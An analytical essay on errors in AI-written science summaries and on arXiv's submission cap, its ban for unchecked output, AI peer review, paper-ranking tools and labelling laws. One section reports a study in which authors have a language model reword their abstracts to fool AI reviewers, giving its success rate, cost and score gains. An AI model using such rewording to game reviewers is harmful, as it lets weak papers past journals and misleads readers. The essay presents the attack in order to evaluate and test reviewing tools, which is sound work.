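People also write inaccurate summaries. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* scored machine-written scientific summaries of cancer research at 88.9% for faithfulness to their sources and expert-written plain-language summaries at 61.6%. This is poor evidence that machines are more accurate than experts, because the two sets came from different collections and had different purposes, and a strict check can penalise the explanations that plain-language summaries add. It is still a reason not to assume that human summaries are free of error.

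The number of people a summary misleads depends on how many read it, how likely it is to be wrong, and how likely readers are to believe the error. Replacing a human writer with a machine can change all three. Suppose 1,000 people each read one of a university's human-written summaries, 10% of the summaries contain a serious error, and 40% of the readers who see an error believe it. Then 40 people are misled. If a machine with the same error rate summarizes papers that previously had no summary, and 4,000 more people read those, another 160 are misled, but 3,600 get an accurate account they would not otherwise have had. That trade-off looks attractive for papers about astronomy, but much less so for papers about drug doses.

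Machine-written summaries may also make errors harder to notice, because one model can repeat the same kind of error in many of them. A reader who doubts a claim can check it against a summary of a second study. If different press officers wrote the two summaries, one may have overstated the result while the other didn't, and the disagreement gives the reader a reason to look closer. If ChatGPT-5 wrote both and turned each cautious finding into "XYZ is an effective treatment", the second summary would seem to confirm the first.

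## Whether screening, submission limits and labels work

Readers miss many errors in machine-written text, so preprint servers, journals and lawmakers are trying to act before readers see it. The main obstacle is that bad papers take less effort to produce than to detect. With an AI tool, Raphael Wimmer of the University of Regensburg needed 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed, according to the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026). Paul Ginsparg, who co-founded arXiv, says in the same post that moderators often can't recognise such papers even by skimming the full text. The post compares the problem to email spam, which is profitable because sending a message costs less than filtering it. A countermeasure therefore has to make bad text harder to submit or easier to find. Labels do neither, and readers still have to sort the good text from the bad.

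### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, one person can submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) reports that moderators previously set such limits at their discretion. Boboris explains that before AI, people could only write papers so fast, so moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that pace. The new cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

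The cap is meant to protect nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who now handle about 1,000 papers a day, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers by other authors can wait days or weeks.

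But the cap delays good papers too, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, admits. Avasthi gives the examples of a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Most researchers will never notice the cap, though, because few write more than two papers a month.

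The cap is also easy to get round because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi points out that paper mills can do the same.

Suppose that 30,000 people submit 40,000 papers in a month: 27,000 send one each, 2,000 send two and 1,000 send nine. A cap of two papers per person per month would reduce the total to 33,000. But if each person with nine papers found four co-authors to submit the other seven, the total would stay at 40,000.

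arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4.4% more than in September, but the cap may still have reduced submissions, because nobody knows how many would have arrived without it. If submissions had kept growing at their average rate of the past two years, arXiv would have received about 41,500, and the cap would seem to have achieved nothing. But growth had recently been much faster, from about 30,000 papers a month between March and July to 40,000 in September. If arXiv would otherwise have received 47,000 in October, the cap stopped or delayed about 5,000, some of which would arrive in November.

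The total is also a poor measure of whether arXiv is achieving its goal of saving moderators' time. If the most prolific authors sent fewer bad papers and other people sent more good ones, the total could rise while the moderators' work became easier. arXiv could publish the share of papers it rejects, the time moderators spend on each, how long authors wait and how many papers each person submits or co-authors. To test the limit fairly, it could allow two papers a month in some randomly chosen subject categories and four in others.

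Such a test should also count submissions to other servers. According to 澎湃新闻, Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, said that papers arXiv turns away will become somebody else's problem. An earlier arXiv rule requires computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, and arXiv may extend this to other fields, according to The Decoder. This leaves the checking to journals, which are getting more submissions themselves.

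Avasthi would rather give faster treatment to papers that come with their data, code and version history. Honest researchers already have these records, and faking them for hundreds of papers would take a lot of work. This approach suits laboratory science better than mathematics, where a paper may consist of little more than a proof.

### A year's ban for unchecked text

In May 2026 arXiv clarified its penalty for authors who post a language model's output without checking it. The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to a statement by Dietterich quoted in 404 Media, such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's offer to make changes left in the text. He wrote that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". The authors lose access for a year, and after that arXiv takes their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has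 accepted them. All listed authors face the penalty, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day.

This rule is fairer to honest authors than a detector would be, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. Its main drawback is that it hurts co-authors who trusted a careless colleague, though it also gives them a reason to read the paper before submission.

arXiv has a lot to find. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and the medical archive PubMed Central. A conservative estimate put the number of invented references at 146,932 in 2025 alone, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might not be able to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI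 content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

A ban can deter people even if arXiv catches few offenders. If it caught 5% of papers with invented references, an author who posted one such paper would have a 5% chance of being banned, while an author who posted one every month would have a 46% chance within a year. Frequent offenders, who cause the most work, would therefore be the most likely to be banned.

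Yin's audit covers the period before the ban, so repeating it would help show whether the ban works. Researchers could compare the change in invented references on arXiv with the change on bioRxiv and SSRN over the same months. They would also have to check whether the remaining references support the claims that cite them, because an author could avoid the ban by using software to remove references that don't exist, without reading the paper any more carefully.

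### Machine reviewers

The AAAI, which runs a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), the AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. It also gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one machine-written review, labelled as such, alongside the human reviews.

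That last figure comes from King and Worthington (2026), *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which compared machine-written reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors considered unusually good. The machine-written reviews did better on every measure. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors usually preferred the machine-written reviews in blind comparisons. The editors' preference is stronger evidence, because an AI judge may favor text that resembles its own.

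King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors assessed reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were machine-written, and rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

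An AI reviewer that gives honest authors good advice can still be a poor gatekeeper if other authors know how to fool it. In July 2026, Science News reported that AI tools for vetting research are easy to fool (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes a method that takes very little effort, in which a language model rewords the abstract without changing the scientific content. The method doesn't require knowing which model will review the paper.

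The strongest version succeeded for about 38% of papers, and for more than half of those that the AI reviewer had initially recommended rejecting. It took about five minutes and cost $1 for a ten-page conference paper. It raised the average rating on a ten-point scale by 1.31 points when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when GPT 5.4 Mini was. Both models are smaller than the best ones available, which may be harder to fool.

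Suppose a journal uses such a tool to screen 100 weak papers, and the tool rejects 80. If all 80 authors had reworded their abstracts first and half of them succeeded, 60 weak papers would get through instead of 20. The journal couldn't easily punish anyone for this, because the rewording is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. Readers would also be left with abstracts worded to pass the tool, and many summaries rely on those abstracts.

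*Flooded Zones Part 1* proposes that journals automatically reject any submission above a set detector score and give authors the same detector to use beforehand. This would at least warn honest authors with imperfect English, but dishonest authors could keep rewording their text until it passed. Detectors also miss most disguised text anyway.

AAAI's approach is safer because people also review each paper, though an inflated machine review could still influence them. 澎湃新闻 reports Dietterich as saying that arXiv is testing language models for moderation but is a long way from using them. Before relying on such a tool, a server or journal could run it on sound papers and papers with known serious errors, once with the original abstracts and once with reworded ones. The server or journal would need to record how many bad papers the tool caught and how many sound ones it rejected each time.

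### Ranking papers by who wrote them

Instead of keeping papers out, software can help readers choose among them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, present a tool from the Chinese company Ant Group that ranks new arXiv papers by topic and by their authors' track records. These records exist on the day a paper appears, whereas citations take months. The tool multiplies five numbers:

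score = relevance × author credit × report bonus × freshness × penalties

Relevance measures how well the title and abstract match the reader's chosen topics. Technical reports by large company teams or under an institution's name get a 25% bonus. Freshness starts to fall after 30 days, and penalties lower the scores of some papers, such as those by a single author the tool can't verify.

Author credit depends mostly on the paper's strongest known author, whom the tool rates from 0 to 5 using existing rankings of researchers.

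| Strongest author | Author credit |
|---|---|
| Nobody the tool recognises | 1.00 |
| Someone who has only worked with known researchers | at most 1.21 |
| A researcher rated 2, in a leading role | 1.38 |
| A researcher rated 5, in a leading role | 1.99 |

If nothing else differs, a top researcher's paper with a relevance of 6 scores 11.9, which is higher than the score of an unknown author's paper with a relevance of 10.

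In a test on 10,386 papers from September and October 2026 that the developers had not used to tune the tool, papers with a recognised author were twice as likely as others to be among the most cited tenth. If 15% of papers have a recognised author, roughly the share in October, about 17% of those papers and 9% of the rest would reach the top tenth. Papers without a recognised author would still make up about three quarters of the most cited tenth.

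The ranking improved less than that doubling suggests. On papers from May to August, adding author credit raised the share of highly cited papers at the top of the list by 3.8 percentage points compared with relevance alone. On the September and October papers, the gain was 1.1 points, or about one more highly cited paper in every 90 recommended. The tool also gives some credit to newcomers who have worked with known researchers, but these newcomers' papers did no better than papers by people who had worked with randomly chosen, similarly active researchers.

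Early citations are a doubtful measure of quality, because people may cite a paper sooner when they know the author's name. A popular ranking tool would strengthen this effect by showing readers famous authors' papers first. Kusumegi and colleagues worried that editors would fall back on reputation once polished writing stopped being a useful clue, and KnowMe is designed to rely on reputation. Specialists could provide a better test by rating papers from the top of both lists without seeing the authors' names.

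Authors could also start tailoring their papers to the ranker. KnowMe gives a topic full weight if the term appears in the title or the abstract's first sentence, but only three quarters if the abstract mentions it once in passing. Moving one phrase could therefore raise that part of the score by a third, and adding a famous co-author would help even more.

The developers have guarded against some tricks. A famous name earns no credit until an affiliation or a shared co-author ties it to the right person. If a first author posts several closely related papers within 30 days, the papers share the author credit. For three papers led by a top researcher, the multiplier falls from 1.99 to 1.33, so splitting one study into three brings less attention to each. The developers added this rule after the main test, so that test didn't measure its effect.

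### Rules about machine authorship

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that text is machine-written if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act to allow more time for a different duty, which requires developers to make their systems' output detectable by software.

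A summary of a vaccine trial would very probably count as a matter of public interest, but a summary of a paper about database design might not. The exception lets publishers either check a text or label it. This choice could improve accuracy if it led more of them to check. But the exception doesn't require the reviewer to compare a summary with the full paper, and a quick read would miss an error like the one in Elsevier's account of the Montebello study.

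An unlabelled text may therefore be machine-written, and a label mostly shows that nobody has taken editorial responsibility for the text. Readers are unlikely to interpret labels this way. In the experiments on disclosure, labels had small and inconsistent effects on trust, and many people didn't notice them. To find out whether the law helps, researchers would need to compare the error rates of labelled and unlabelled summaries and test whether readers have more trust in the more accurate ones.

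EurekAlert! bans AI-generated text from its press releases. Honest press offices have to write releases themselves, while others can ignore the rule with little risk, and there are no published figures on how many offices ignore it. Liang and colleagues estimated the share of machine-written text on other press release services, and applying their method to EurekAlert! would show whether its share is lower. Even full compliance wouldn't guarantee accurate releases, since press officers exaggerate too.

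Rules on disclosing AI use are diverging. arXiv requires authors to disclose significant use. ACM no longer requires disclosure of AI help with writing, but still requires it when authors use AI in the research itself, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*. That blog post, which by its own account was mostly written by an AI, argues that a statement such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing" is almost useless because it doesn't show whether the model corrected typos or invented a citation. The criticism is fair now that most biomedical papers show signs of a language model. A truthful note that an author had checked every claim against the results would be more useful to readers.

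### Five best papers

Carl Bergstrom's proposal to judge scientists on their five best papers would discourage thin papers and help careful researchers, whom a simple count puts at a disadvantage. The main drawback would be the extra work for the people judging. A committee with 200 applicants would have to read 1,000 papers, and if it handed them to an AI reviewer, applicants would have a reason to tailor their writing to that reviewer.

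The proposal might also reduce volume less than it seems. A sixth paper brought no benefit in the earlier example, where all projects were equally valuable, but scientists often can't tell in advance which of their papers will be important. They could therefore gain by writing many papers and submitting the best five. If each paper has a 10% chance of being important, someone who writes five has a 41% chance of at least one success, while someone who writes 30 has a 96% chance. Even if the 30 are so thin that each has only a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success is 45%.

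Committees could counter this by judging how thorough each paper is as well as how much attention it has received. If some universities adopted the proposal before others, researchers could compare how many papers each university's scientists wrote before and after adoption, and have specialists rate a random sample of those papers. The sample would need to come from all of the papers, because five chosen by their author would look good under almost any system.

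### What reaches a social media post

Most of these measures apply to papers or press releases, while many readers first hear about a study in a post that nobody has reviewed.

| Measure | Acts mainly on | Does it reach social media posts? |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's cap | Volume | No |
| arXiv's ban | Accuracy, but only obvious faults | No |
| Machine reviewers | Accuracy and quality | No |
| KnowMe | Which papers readers see | No |
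| EU labelling rule | Origin | Some posts by organisations |
| EurekAlert!'s ban | Origin | No |
| Five best papers | Volume | No |

Limiting papers might reduce the number of posts slightly, but people can still write any number of posts about each paper.

The EU rule is the only one in the table that covers posts directly, and it has large gaps. It doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist who posts a chatbot's summary of a preprint doesn't have to label it. Springer Nature's ready-made posts could also go out unlabelled. The company asks authors to review them first, and an author who did so and took responsibility would probably meet the rule's exception.

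The people who make posts in bulk are easier to reach than the hobbyists. A publisher could run each post through a claim checker before offering it to the author, and show the author the passage in the paper behind each claim. This would take the author a few minutes. To test it, the publisher could give the checked version to a randomly chosen half of its authors, then have specialists count the unsupported claims in the posts both groups publish.
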